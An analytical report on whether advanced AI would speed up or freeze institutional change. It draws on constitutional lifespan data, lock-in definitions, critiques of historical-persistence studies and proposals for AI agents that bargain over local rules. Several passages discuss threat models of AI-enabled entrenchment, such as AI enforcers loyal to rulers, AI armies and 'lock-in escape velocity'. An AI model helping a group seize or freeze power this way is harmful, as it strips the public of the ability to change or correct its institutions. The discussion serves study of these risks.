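# Will advanced AI speed up institutional change or freeze it?

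## The dispute and its terms

Economists, philosophers and AI policy researchers disagree, often without addressing one another, about whether advanced artificial intelligence would make laws, constitutions and governments easier or harder to replace. These institutions last for very different lengths of time. The Constitution of the United States took effect in 1789 and is still in force, with 27 amendments, while most national constitutions since then have had much shorter lives.

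Advanced AI could plausibly make institutions easier to change. Changing a constitution takes years of organising, persuading and counting supporters. If each citizen had an AI agent that knew their views and could bargain with everyone else's agents, much of that work would disappear, and so would the protection it gives existing laws.

It is about as plausible that advanced AI would freeze institutions instead. A government could train an AI system to understand the constitution and enforce it, and build police and military machines that obey the system. In a dispute, officials could reload the original copy of the system and ask it for a ruling. The philosopher William MacAskill describes such a scheme in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and compares it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

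The two sides disagree about how advanced AI will affect the replacement rate, which is the chance that an institution still in place gives way to another in a given year. The skeptical case against frozen futures is that advanced AI raises this rate, so future institutions will not last as long as past ones. The entrenchment case is that AI-backed enforcement lowers the rate, so they will last at least as long as past ones. In these arguments, "advanced AI" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

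### Institutions and the cost of changing them

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal rules such as laws, informal norms such as conventions, and the way people enforce both. He distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organizations such as firms, parties and agencies, which are the players.

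In this report, an institution is a rule or organization that structures how people deal with one another, together with whatever makes them comply. The definition covers both rules and organizations because writers on AI tend not to separate them, and treating them together is convenient for this dispute. It includes enforcement because a constitution that nobody enforces is only a document. People who expect AI to entrench institutions think it will take over that enforcement.

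Persistence is how long a stated feature of an institution lasts before something replaces it. The feature must be stated because some features of an institution last longer than others. The US Constitution has persisted as a founding document since 1789, but its rule that state legislatures choose senators ended in 1913.

Path dependence, unlike persistence, means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The side of the road a country drives on is both persistent and path-dependent. Taxation is persistent but not very path-dependent, since almost any history would have produced some form of it. In a separate paper, North called institutional change "overwhelmingly incremental and path dependent". He reasoned that the parts of an institutional system support one another and that people gain from using the arrangements others already use, so replacing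 one part is hard.

Much of the argument depends on transaction costs, the costs of finding the parties to a deal, bargaining with them and enforcing the deal. North credits Ronald Coase with connecting these costs to institutions. If bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the arrangement that gives the largest total income, whatever rules they started with. Because bargaining is costly, the rules matter, and the people with the power to write formal rules tend to write them in their own interest. Wallis and North estimated that 45 percent of US national product in 1970 went to the part of the economy that handles transactions.

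North also thought that political deals are much harder to measure and enforce than commercial ones, because voters and legislators exchange votes for promises. So a technology that makes it easier to agree on a delivery contract would not necessarily help people agree on a constitution.

### Lock-in

The most careful definition of lock-in comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

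- Beforehand, there is "notable uncertainty" about what the feature will be like in the long run.
- Afterwards, that uncertainty is "significantly reduced", and only "a much smaller set of possibilities" keep a probability that is more than trivial.

Suppose ten forms of world government each have a 10 percent chance of prevailing in the long run, and a treaty then raises one of them to 95 percent. The treaty is a lock-in event, even if the favoured form takes another century to appear. Human extinction is also a lock-in event. If independent groups scattered into space and made global coordination permanently infeasible, that would lock in disunity.

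Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "probability" here to mean the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations but still had to treat things like the weather as random.

They contrast this with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The precipice* (2020), where lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". But a change can only be impossible for someone, and this definition doesn't specify for whom. Suppose an AI system runs the police and has a built-in aversion to amending the constitution. It has the physical power to permit an amendment but never will. Ord's definition requires us to decide whether change is possible in that society, while a definition in terms of probabilities does not. Ord also had a somewhat different purpose, which was to classify catastrophes (extinction, unrecoverable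 collapse, unrecoverable dystopia) by what they lock in.

The probabilistic definition also has a drawback, which Finnveden and his coauthors admit. It does not distinguish a society that rashly froze its current opinions from one that reached a settled view after thinking for a very long time and would still listen to a good argument, because both are unlikely to change.

MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he finds the term awkward. It suggests that change is impossible, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in charge could change course at any time but don't. The definition also has no clear threshold, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which has three conditions: the effect could easily not have happened, it lasts for a meaningful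 fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. The third condition is unnecessary if the question is only how long institutions will last.

The timescales in this literature are very long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call even a temporary freezing of the world's values "lock-in" if it lasts at least millions of years. A constitution that lasted a thousand years would outlast every written constitution now in force, but it would fall short of that threshold by a factor of a thousand. Institutions could therefore become far more durable than any in history without anything being locked in. Showing that million-year stability is impossible would also not settle whether the next constitution lasts ten years or five hundred.

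### What can persist

People who expect AI to unsettle institutions and people who expect it to freeze them often mean different things by "institutions". At least four things can persist: particular rules, the regime that makes them, the distribution of power and wealth, and the values of those in power.

Rules can change very quickly while the political regime stays the same. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond reports that taxis in New York fell from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent in the five years after ride-sharing apps arrived, and that control of the market shifted from a public commission towards private platforms. Hammond calls this a regime change in microcosm, but it was confined to the taxi market, and the city went on electing its mayor and council as usual.

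The distribution of wealth can outlast rules too, even rules that people renegotiate all the time. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes that AI agents settle disputes over noise, traffic and building by constant bargaining. He acknowledges that somebody still has to start out with either the right to make noise or the right to quiet. Whoever has that right ends up richer and can bid more in the next round, so the same families could stay rich even as the rules keep changing.

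MacAskill says that values matter much more to him than the survival of a particular person or regime. He thinks that if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, which country had won could still shape the long-run future, even if its form of government later changed dramatically. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, likewise defines lock-in by who holds power and which religions or ideologies dominate.

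Much of the disagreement is therefore only apparent. MacAskill's claim is about values, and it could be true even if minor rules, such as those for parking, change constantly. The two sides do disagree about regimes and the distribution of power.

### The skeptical case

No single author sets out the whole of this argument. Assembled from several, it runs:

1. Institutions have the form they have partly because it is expensive to find partners, bargain and enforce agreements.
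2. AI will make all of these much cheaper.
3. When change is cheaper, people will reopen their rules and agreements more often.
4. Firms, states and value systems will keep competing, and arrangements that fall behind will disappear.
5. New technologies will arrive faster and undo the rules that people built around the old ones.
6. So the replacement rate will rise, and past persistence overstates how long future institutions will last.

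Hammond builds on North's claim about costs and institutional form. He expects AI to change transaction costs so dramatically that it dislodges the basic structures inherited from the early twentieth century. Part II of *AI and Leviathan* describes liberal democracy as the product of a "contingent technological equilibrium" that AI will almost certainly change. Hammond is also the best source for the premise about technology, and he uses ride-sharing as his model. In a later interview with Forethought, however, he discussed what happens when governments can use AI to enforce existing laws more perfectly, which might well help those laws last.

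Krier comes closest to saying that rules will be reopened more often. He writes that agents would make the question of who starts with which right "explicit, contestable, and cheap to renegotiate". But he wants some rules, such as basic property rights and contract enforcement, to stay fixed by mutual agreement, since nobody invests if ownership is always up for discussion. He also expects agents to settle on stable arrangements for most issues, because endless bargaining uses up computing power. His argument therefore supports the skeptic's position on rules like noise ordinances, but offers little support for it on constitutions.

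The premise about competition comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on Overcoming Bias, he objects that immortality would not by itself make a ruler stable. Firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, he says, yet their values change a great deal, and software degrades even though it does not die. He doubts that any one power will take over the world unless AI makes a sudden enormous leap. But he allows that competition might eventually lead to convergence on whatever values are fittest, and he thinks central bodies set up to restrain competition would bring convergence sooner.

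How far AI has already lowered the costs of bargaining is less clear than some of these writers' confidence suggests. In late 2026, offices routinely use AI systems to draft and summarise legal documents, but current sources on negotiation and monitoring mostly offer forecasts. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs, but presents agents that negotiate and verify on our behalf as a vision of the coming era. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity*, describe agents as "poised" to reduce these costs.

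In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain that writers of speculative non-fiction write as if AGI would dissolve every human institution, and handle complexity less carefully than novelists do.

### The entrenchment case

This argument has a more unified literature behind it:

1. Past orders ended for a fairly short list of reasons: outside attack, the death of leaders and generations, new technology, and revolt from within.
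2. AGI would let rulers remove the internal causes. AI officials do not age, rulers can restore them from copies, and if they reliably share the regime's goals they will not join a coup.
3. A sufficiently dominant power, or a set of powers that can all defend themselves easily, would have little to fear from outside.
4. New inventions would stop upsetting things at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies exist.
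5. Some powerful people will want to preserve their order, and can turn a short hold on power into a long one.
6. So the replacement rate will fall, and past persistence is a lower bound on future persistence.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the list of causes and most of the argument that AGI could remove them. MacAskill and Karnofsky broadly agree, although Karnofsky says competition between societies seems to be the source of change that technology is least likely to end. MacAskill defends the premise about motives most fully. He describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty.

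The last step is the weak one, and it goes further than its own sources. Finnveden and his coauthors describe their claims as mostly about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood". They conclude from the historical record that past instability "shouldn't be taken as strong evidence that stability will be impossible". This answers an objection to the possibility of stability, but it doesn't establish a minimum for how long future institutions will last. Engineers who worked out why old ships sank might learn that a nearly unsinkable ship is possible, but to know that the next ship will float for at least as long as the old ones did, they would also need to know what its builders are going to do.

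MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that events within our lifetimes will have persistently path-dependent effects, and he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century. Neither estimate implies that institutions in general will last at least as long as they used to. Karnofsky is more guarded. He says that a government that could achieve lock-in might not choose to, and that he is far from confident in his thinking on the subject.

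Part of the case for entrenchment also supports its skeptics. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that AGI could think much faster than people do, and that if wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, humans would live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. They offer this as a reason leaders would make sacrifices for stability, since without it they might not keep their power, or even survive, for a natural lifespan.

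## What past persistence says about future persistence

Both sides compare future institutions with past ones, so the comparison depends on how long institutions have lasted so far. The best figures are for national constitutions, because a constitution has a start date and usually an end date.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every new constitution, amendment and suspension from 1789 to 2006 in every independent state except the United Kingdom. Of the 792 constitutional systems they counted, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force.

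By their definition, a constitution ends when it is replaced or formally suspended, but not when it is amended. A change is an amendment if the people making it follow the constitution's own procedure, and a replacement if they don't. The US Constitution therefore replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the founders ignored the procedure in the Articles.

Replacing a constitution usually changes it much more than amending it does. Elkins and his coauthors compared constitutional texts on 92 features. After a year with amendments, a constitution correlated with its earlier text at 0.98, while a replacement correlated with its predecessor at only 0.53. But the distinction is sometimes only nominal. South Korea has repeatedly overhauled its whole constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and announced a new constitution.

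The full lifespans of the 192 constitutions still in force are unknown. One adopted in 2000, for example, had lasted six years by 2006. Recording its lifespan as six years would make constitutions look too fragile, and dropping it would discard the evidence that it survived that long. The usual solution is event-history analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. For each age, the analyst takes the constitutions that reached it and calculates what share ended then. The constitution from 2000 counts as a survivor for its first six years and is then left out of the calculation.

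By this method, half of all constitutions end by age 18, and 19 percent last to age 50. About 7 percent last less than two years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the follow-up book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. The publisher's page for the book gives nine, but 19 fits the earlier survival curve. Lifespans vary widely by region. The mean is about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe.

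If the chance of replacement is the same every year, a median lifespan of 19 years implies a 3.6 percent chance each year, since 0.964 to the 19th power is about one half. The chance of lasting a century is then one half to the power of 100/19, or 2.6 percent.

The real rate is not constant. In the 2007 paper the risk peaks at around age ten and again at around thirty-five, and constitutions do not seem to become safe until they are almost fifty. The book has a smoother curve. According to an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the risk reaches about 27 deaths per 1,000 at age fifteen and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. (Norwegian divorces follow a similar curve, but peak at year six.)

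These levels do not fit the nineteen-year median, because an annual risk that never went above 2.7 percent would leave about 60 percent of constitutions still in force after nineteen years. The way the risk changes with age is probably more reliable than its level. If 19 percent of constitutions reach fifty and the risk then stays at 2 percent a year, about 7 percent reach a hundred, rather than 2.6 percent. That is still a small minority. Elkins and colleagues also warn that they have too few old constitutions to say much about risks after fifty.

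All these figures are about constitutional documents, which can be replaced without much change in who rules. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, under government that Elkins and colleagues describe as consistently authoritarian. Chile, by contrast, kept Pinochet's 1980 constitution, heavily amended, after it returned to democracy. Across the sample, only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime.

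### Effects that last for centuries

Economists have also looked much further back, testing whether features of a place predict outcomes there centuries later. One study links massacres of Jews in German towns during the Black Death to antisemitic violence in the same towns between the world wars, almost six hundred years later. Other studies link the medieval Church's reach to modern individualism, free Italian cities of the Middle Ages to civic life today, and the slave trade to present-day mistrust in Africa.

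*Persistence* (2023), a critical review on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, replicates results from seven of these papers. The reviewer rates the evidence for a lasting correlation as strong in one paper, moderate in five and weak in one. The reviewer concludes that the seven papers together provide "moderate evidence" of long-term causal effects passed down through parents.

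The effects are also fairly small. On average, a one standard deviation difference in the historical variable goes with a difference of roughly 0.28 standard deviations in the modern one. In the papers that try to isolate cause and effect, the figure is 0.11. If the historical variable were the only predictor, these effects would account for about 8 percent and 1 percent of the variation between places. The past could therefore have a real effect for six centuries while other factors accounted for almost all the differences between places.

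Many of the correlations may not be real. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly noted that papers in this field often report unusually high t-statistics, of four, five or more. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value beyond 2 in either direction should turn up by chance only about one time in twenty, so values of five look like overwhelming proof.

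That reasoning assumes that each town is a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring towns are not. Kelly compares the income of towns to height on a map. Rich towns tend to have rich neighbours, so the map shows rolling hills instead of random spikes. A map of medieval heresy trials would also show rolling hills. The peaks on one map will often line up with peaks or valleys on the other, even if income and heresy trials are unrelated. The standard formula treats a few hundred towns as independent evidence, but there are perhaps only a handful of hills.

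Kelly measured the problem by generating pairs of unrelated random maps, sampling both at 200 points on a square and testing for a relationship. When the correlation between points faded out over about three-tenths of the square's width, nearly half of the tests gave a t-statistic above 2, and a quarter gave one above 3. The t-statistic had to reach 5.5 to be as unlikely by chance as 2 is supposed to be. He then checked 27 studies from leading journals against noise of this kind, and only about a quarter held up. In *Understanding Persistence*, a follow-up on 25 studies, he found that simple controls for geographic trends typically cut the effect by more than half.

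Conley and Kelly (2024), in a new paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested 30 studies with better tools. For the 24 studies where it was practical, they replaced the historical variable with random noise that had a similar geographic pattern. About 5 percent of these fake variables should look significant under a sound method, but 27 percent did in the median study under the original methods. They also reran all 30 regressions with flexible controls for geographic trends, and calculated the margin of error from a few large blocks of territory instead of from individual places. Only two results, one about the Inquisition and one about folklore, stayed significant at the 5 percent level. The pogrom study narrowly missed that threshold, and the study of the medieval Church, which the reviewer in *Persistence* had rated strongest, was far from it.

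With only four blocks, an estimate needs a t-statistic of 3.2 to pass this test, so some real effects will fail. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not disproving individual studies, and that history's legacy might be overwhelming or trivial: "we just cannot tell with the data at hand." Müller and Watson raise a related statistical concern in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024), which shows that strong dependence between neighbouring places produces false positives even after the usual corrections. Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, has since helped publish software for detecting the problem, which Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) describe in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*.

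Even the studies that hold up are weak evidence about how long institutions last. The German governments of 1349 were all gone by 1933, so if hatred persisted in the same towns, it outlasted many regimes. That would be evidence about the persistence of values, MacAskill's main concern. The record of constitutions is a better guide to how long institutions last. The median lifespan of a constitution is calculated from when constitutions began and ended, so spatial noise cannot inflate it. But the estimates of what makes constitutions last longer come from regressions and deserve more caution.

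### Survivorship bias

People who argue that institutions can last a very long time usually cite ones that did, such as the US Constitution, or Sweden's constitution, which lasted 165 years until it was replaced in 1974. Most of the institutions that didn't last have been forgotten.

If all 792 constitutions had faced the same 3.6 percent risk of ending each year, and all had started early enough to be able to reach 100 years, about 21 would have done so by luck. Historians who studied only those 21 could mistakenly credit their survival to wise design.

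Luck alone does not explain why some constitutions last so long. The US Constitution had lasted 217 years by the time of the 2007 paper. If every constitution had a constant 3.6 percent chance of ending each year, we would expect only about 0.3 of the 792 to last that long. Either some constitutions are much safer than others from the start, or constitutions become safer with age.

These two explanations are hard to tell apart because fragile constitutions fail first. Suppose half of all constitutions have a constant 6 percent annual risk of failing and the other half have a constant 1 percent risk. The average risk starts at 3.5 percent. After fifty years, nearly all the fragile ones are gone and the average risk among the survivors is about 1.4 percent, although no constitution has become safer. So the falling risk in the real data does not show that institutions become more durable after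 a few decades, and we can't assume that a new AI-backed constitution would become safer just by aging.

The same bias can affect the centuries-long correlations. Researchers who test many outcomes and publish the ones related to the past will find a lot of persistence. *Persistence* calculates that one well-known result, which links ancestral use of the plough to women's employment today, would lose statistical significance if the researchers had tested as few as two hypotheses.

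A fair sample of political orders built to last must include the ones that failed. In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention one such failure, Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after 12 years.

### Splitting the rate by cause

An average lifespan does not say what ended the lives, and AI will probably affect some causes of death more than others. Five causes cover most of the dispute:

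- Negotiated reform, where those able to block a change agree to it.
- Outside rivals, who conquer the country or outcompete it.
- New technology, which makes the old rules unworkable.
- Revolt or coup.
- Succession, where a leader dies or leaves and the next one wants something else.

If each replacement has one cause, the overall rate is the sum of the rates for the separate causes. Elkins and colleagues estimate how much events such as coups and military defeats raise the risk of replacement, but this does not tell us what share of deaths each cause accounts for. The numbers in the following table are therefore invented. They are chosen so that the past rates add up to 3.65 percent a year, which gives a median of 19 years. (This is a continuous rate. It corresponds to the 3.6 percent chance of replacement over a whole year, and dividing 0.693 by it gives the median.)

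| Cause (invented rates, percent per year) | Past | Faster reform and technology, other causes suppressed | All causes suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated reform | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Outside rivals | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| New technology | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Revolt or coup | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Succession | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 3.65 | about 5.7 | 0.365 |
| Median life | 19 years | 12 years | 190 years |

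In the 12-year scenario, AI triples the rate of negotiated reform, multiplies the rate of technological disruption by five, and cuts the rates of coups, conquest and succession crises to a tenth. The typical institution still ends sooner than before, though someone who had studied only coups would have predicted that it would last longer. In the 190-year scenario, enforcement cuts the rates of all five causes to a tenth.

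"History overstates future persistence" and "history is a lower bound" are both claims about the total rate at which institutions end, so neither follows from a change in one cause alone. With these numbers, if AI cuts endings from rivals, revolt and succession by a factor of ten, endings from reform and technology together would have to become about 2.3 times as frequent to keep the total unchanged. A smaller increase would support the entrenchment case, and a larger one would support the skeptical case. The threshold depends on the starting mix of causes, so the dispute depends on what ended institutions in the past as well as on what AI will do.

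Removing one cause of change also has less effect than one might expect, because the other causes remain. In the example, abolishing succession raises the median from 19 years to 22. Finnveden and his coauthors report a similar estimate for real dictators by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who calculated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right if dictators usually fall before they die of old age, but those who do die in office are followed by successors who change a great deal.

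The remaining causes matter even more over the very long timescales in the literature on lock-in. A median life of a million years requires a total rate more than 50,000 times lower than the historical one. If four of the causes vanished and the fifth ran at 0.01 percent a year, the median would be about 7,000 years, which is extraordinarily long for a constitution but far short of a million. To reach a million years, a government would have to suppress every cause, including any that nobody has thought of. Whether an order could reach a state it never leaves is a separate question.

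### History as a lower bound

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove the old causes of institutional collapse. If it did, past instability would be weak evidence against future stability.

Past lifespans are a lower bound on how long institutions will last in the future only if the things that used to end institutions become rarer and no other cause grows enough to offset this. We cannot establish the second condition from the historical record.

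Their list of causes also omits negotiated reform, which the skeptical case relies on most, though they say the list isn't meant to be exhaustive. With the invented numbers, eliminating all four listed causes leaves only reform, at 1 percent a year, and gives a median life of 69 years, well above the historical figure. If reform then became four times as common, the median would fall to 17 years, slightly below the historical figure.

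Reform needs the consent of those who can block it, and rulers with a loyal AI army might be the only people who can. If so, reform would happen as often as those rulers wanted, and the lifespans of old constitutions are little help in predicting what they would want.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects to an earlier step in the historical argument. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which takes many shapes while hot and then sets. He sees a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" and thinks the world is now in a plastic period like China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before one culture hardened. Schliesser complains that MacAskill never offers a metric of social plasticity and elsewhere describes the present as homogeneous, with a single global culture. He adds that the Hundred Schools period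 is also known as the Warring States period. On his reading, the lack of an empire helped keep ideas diverse, so a theory of rigidity should look at institutions as well as technology.

The complaint about measurement is fair, but for constitutions the replacement rate partly answers it. That rate gives mixed support to MacAskill's pattern. Individual constitutions do seem less likely to be replaced once they are old, for whatever reason, but constitutions in general have not become longer-lasting. The average constitution lasted 21 years through the First World War and has lasted 12 since. Elkins and colleagues warn against reading too much into the raw averages, because the mix of countries and circumstances changed, but the trend towards shorter lives remains after they control for a range of other factors.

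However, the replacement rate alone does not measure malleability, since it would rank the Dominican Republic among the most malleable societies on earth. A better measure would combine how often an institution is replaced with how different the new one is. The textual comparison between old and new constitutions is a first step toward measuring that difference.

Nothing similar exists for values, which are what MacAskill's claim is about. The closest research is on correlations that last for centuries, and the reviewer in *Persistence* says it is an open question whether such effects usually fade, stay constant or grow over time. So Schliesser is right that nobody has measured how malleable values are. Values may still become less malleable, but the claim that "the world is unusually malleable now, and will soon be less so" is a conjecture about technology with little historical measurement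 behind it.

### History as an overstatement

The skeptical inference has a different weakness, because it ignores how the causes affect one another. It assumes that institutions won't last as long if reform becomes easier, but for constitutions, most of the evidence links easier reform to longer survival.

Elkins and colleagues explain this with a model of an ambitious president who wants to do something the constitution forbids, perhaps because of a war or an approaching term limit. If others seem likely to enforce the constitution, the president may give up. Otherwise, the president can either amend the constitution by its own rules or get rid of it. The easier the constitution is to amend, the more attractive amending it becomes.

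Getúlio Vargas could not stand for re-election under Brazil's 1934 constitution, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina faced similar limits, but their constitutions were easier to amend. They got amendments, and the constitutions survived.

The same pattern appears in the full dataset. The researchers used each constitution's formal procedures to estimate how easy it was to amend, since a count of amendments would partly reflect how turbulent the country was. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder. If the risk of ending were constant, it would be roughly 0.7 percent a year for the easier constitution and 4.1 percent for the harder one. Courts with the power to reinterpret the constitution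 also seemed to prolong its life.

Countries choose their own amendment rules, so some of this gap may come from whatever made them choose flexible ones. Long, detailed constitutions also lasted slightly longer than short ones, which fits the theory badly because the researchers expected long ones to be less adaptable. But the gap between 70 and 13 percent is large, and it counts against the simple version of the skeptical case. Of the five causes, easier reform probably reduces revolts and coups, so tripling the first number in the column may lower another.

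The theory is compatible with the skeptic's argument about technology. It predicts that a rigid constitution will do well when technology and circumstances change slowly, and badly when change is fast. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. If AI speeds up technological change, constitutions that are hard to amend would be in more danger, while flexible ones might survive by changing constantly.

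Whether that counts as persistence depends on the feature in question. Easy amendment makes particular rules change more often but makes the constitution containing them less likely to be replaced. A skeptic could reasonably say that a constitution rewritten clause by clause has effectively been replaced. At the historical pace, if each year with amendments leaves a text correlated at 0.98 with the previous version and the changes compound, about thirty such years would take it as far from the original as an outright replacement does. If AI agents could negotiate a year's worth of amendments every month, the same change would take about two and a half years.

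## Cheaper bargaining and cheaper rule changes

Whether people would amend their rules that quickly depends on what stops them now, which according to the skeptical case is mostly cost. A rule survives when the people it affects would spend more on finding one another, agreeing on a new rule and enforcing it than they would gain in total from the change. AI lowers these costs, so more rules become worth changing.

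Suppose a town bans deliveries before 8 a.m. Allowing them from 6 a.m. would be worth $9,000 to the shops on one street and would cost its 40 households $150 each in lost sleep, or $6,000 in total. The joint gain from changing the rule would be $3,000. But finding out what each household would accept would cost $60 per household, or $2,400. A lawyer would charge $1,500 to write the agreement, and checking that the vans kept to it would cost $1,100. These costs total $5,000, which is more than the gain, so nobody pursues the change and the ban stays. If AI agents could do the same work for a tenth of the price, it would cost $500 and the street would be $2,500 better off.

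People would also update the rule more often. Shops and residents come and go, so delivery hours slowly go out of date. If the gain from updating the hours grows by $1,000 a year, an update is worth making every five years at the old cost and every six months at the new one. The skeptical case depends on these repeated updates, because replacing outdated rules just once would raise the replacement rate only briefly.

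The example leaves out the town council. If changing the ban also requires a public hearing that costs $4,000 in everyone's time, and AI doesn't make the hearing cheaper, the total cost falls from $9,000 to $4,500. That is still more than the change is worth, so the ban stays.

### Coase's reasoning

The same street illustrates Coase's point about free bargaining. If the households have a right to quiet, the shops can pay them between $6,000 and $9,000 to give it up, and both sides gain. If the shops have a right to deliver, the households would offer at most $6,000 to stop the vans, and the shops would refuse. The vans come at 6 a.m. under either rule, and the rule only determines whether the shops pay the households.

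Samuel Hammond, in his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes much of what governments do to the high cost of bargaining. A government could in principle create property rights over the air and let the owners negotiate with polluters, but it is easier to tax polluters according to an estimate of the harm. On this view, uniform rules substitute for bargains that would have cost too much, and should become less common once bargaining is cheap.

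The historical evidence only partly supports this. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the spread of railroads and the telegraph across the United States between 1817 and 1905. Politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Where monitoring was hard, the state stayed small and ran on personal trust. Easier monitoring therefore changed the institution, as the skeptical case predicts, but it produced a larger central bureaucracy instead of more private bargaining.

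Coase's reasoning also creates a problem for the skeptical case. If bargaining is free, people can get what they want by trading the rights that a rule gives them, so they have less reason to change the rule. The shops and households could agree to ignore the delivery ban and leave it on the books for decades. Cheaper bargaining therefore lowers the benefit of changing a rule as well as the cost. I expect the benefit to fall most for rules that people can contract around, such as the default terms of a lease. People would still want to change rules that the authorities enforce regardless of what neighbours agree, such as most zoning.

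### Krier's proposal

Krier gives the most detailed picture of a society that bargains constantly. In it, everyone has a personal agent that learns their preferences and circumstances and negotiates with millions of other agents for them. If your child has asthma, your agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter your street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, and either pays you and your neighbours or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour is in labour and must get to hospital, the agents drop the price to clear the road. Automated escrow would enforce most of these small contracts, with the courts as a backstop.

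Krier applies the same idea to a scheme in his old London neighbourhood that closed roads to cars at certain times and annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. With agents, taxis could pay a fee to cut through. This is an example of bargaining around a rule, because the restriction would remain and drivers would buy exceptions to it.

Bargaining gets harder when many people must all agree. Suppose a developer needs every nearby homeowner's consent to put up an ugly building. Any one of them can hold out for a very high price. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating might make the deal fail and would not increase their own payment, since everyone is paid the same clearing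 price.

This does not work for the homeowner who sets the price. Say three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all of them must agree and all get the same amount, the club has to ask for $90,000. If the third owner claims to need $40,000, the club asks for $120,000. A developer willing to pay $150,000 will accept, and the third owner gains an extra $10,000 by lying. A developer willing to pay only $100,000 will walk away from a deal that would have benefited everyone.

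The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Faster communication does not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Krier proposes two further remedies for exaggeration. The first is to tax people on the value they claim, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. Anyone who says their property is worth $10 million in order to block a development would have to pay tax on that valuation. At an annual rate of 2 percent, that would be $200,000 a year. The second is to require a coalition that vetoes a project to compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as would-be tenants facing higher rents. Agents would calculate the losses and handle the payments.

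These charges would probably discourage holdouts, but Krier describes his clubs as voluntary, and a homeowner who can already veto a building for free has no reason to join one that taxes vetoes. A legislature would have to impose the tax over homeowners' objections, which is the kind of political fight the scheme was supposed to replace.

Where the system did work, rules for noise, kerb space and peak electricity rates would adjust continuously as new bids came in, with no need to wait years for a city council vote. Krier calls this a shift in governance "from statute to thermostat". A noise limit might then last for minutes and the bidding system that sets it for generations.

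Krier would put shared values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to an equal vote regardless of wealth instead of pricing them. He would also leave the constitutional question of who starts with which rights to democratic politics rather than bargaining, although he calls the present political system ossified, slow and captured. Agents could improve it by deliberating for citizens and delegating their votes on each topic to trusted experts. He admits that this risks "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale", where residents could use agents to object to every project near them.

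### What economists expect in markets

Shahidi and colleagues make more specific predictions, though about markets rather than laws. People usually want to finish a negotiation quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. In their example, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental for summer 2027. Agents would also take on tasks that nobody would otherwise bother with, and the argument about reopening rules depends on this.

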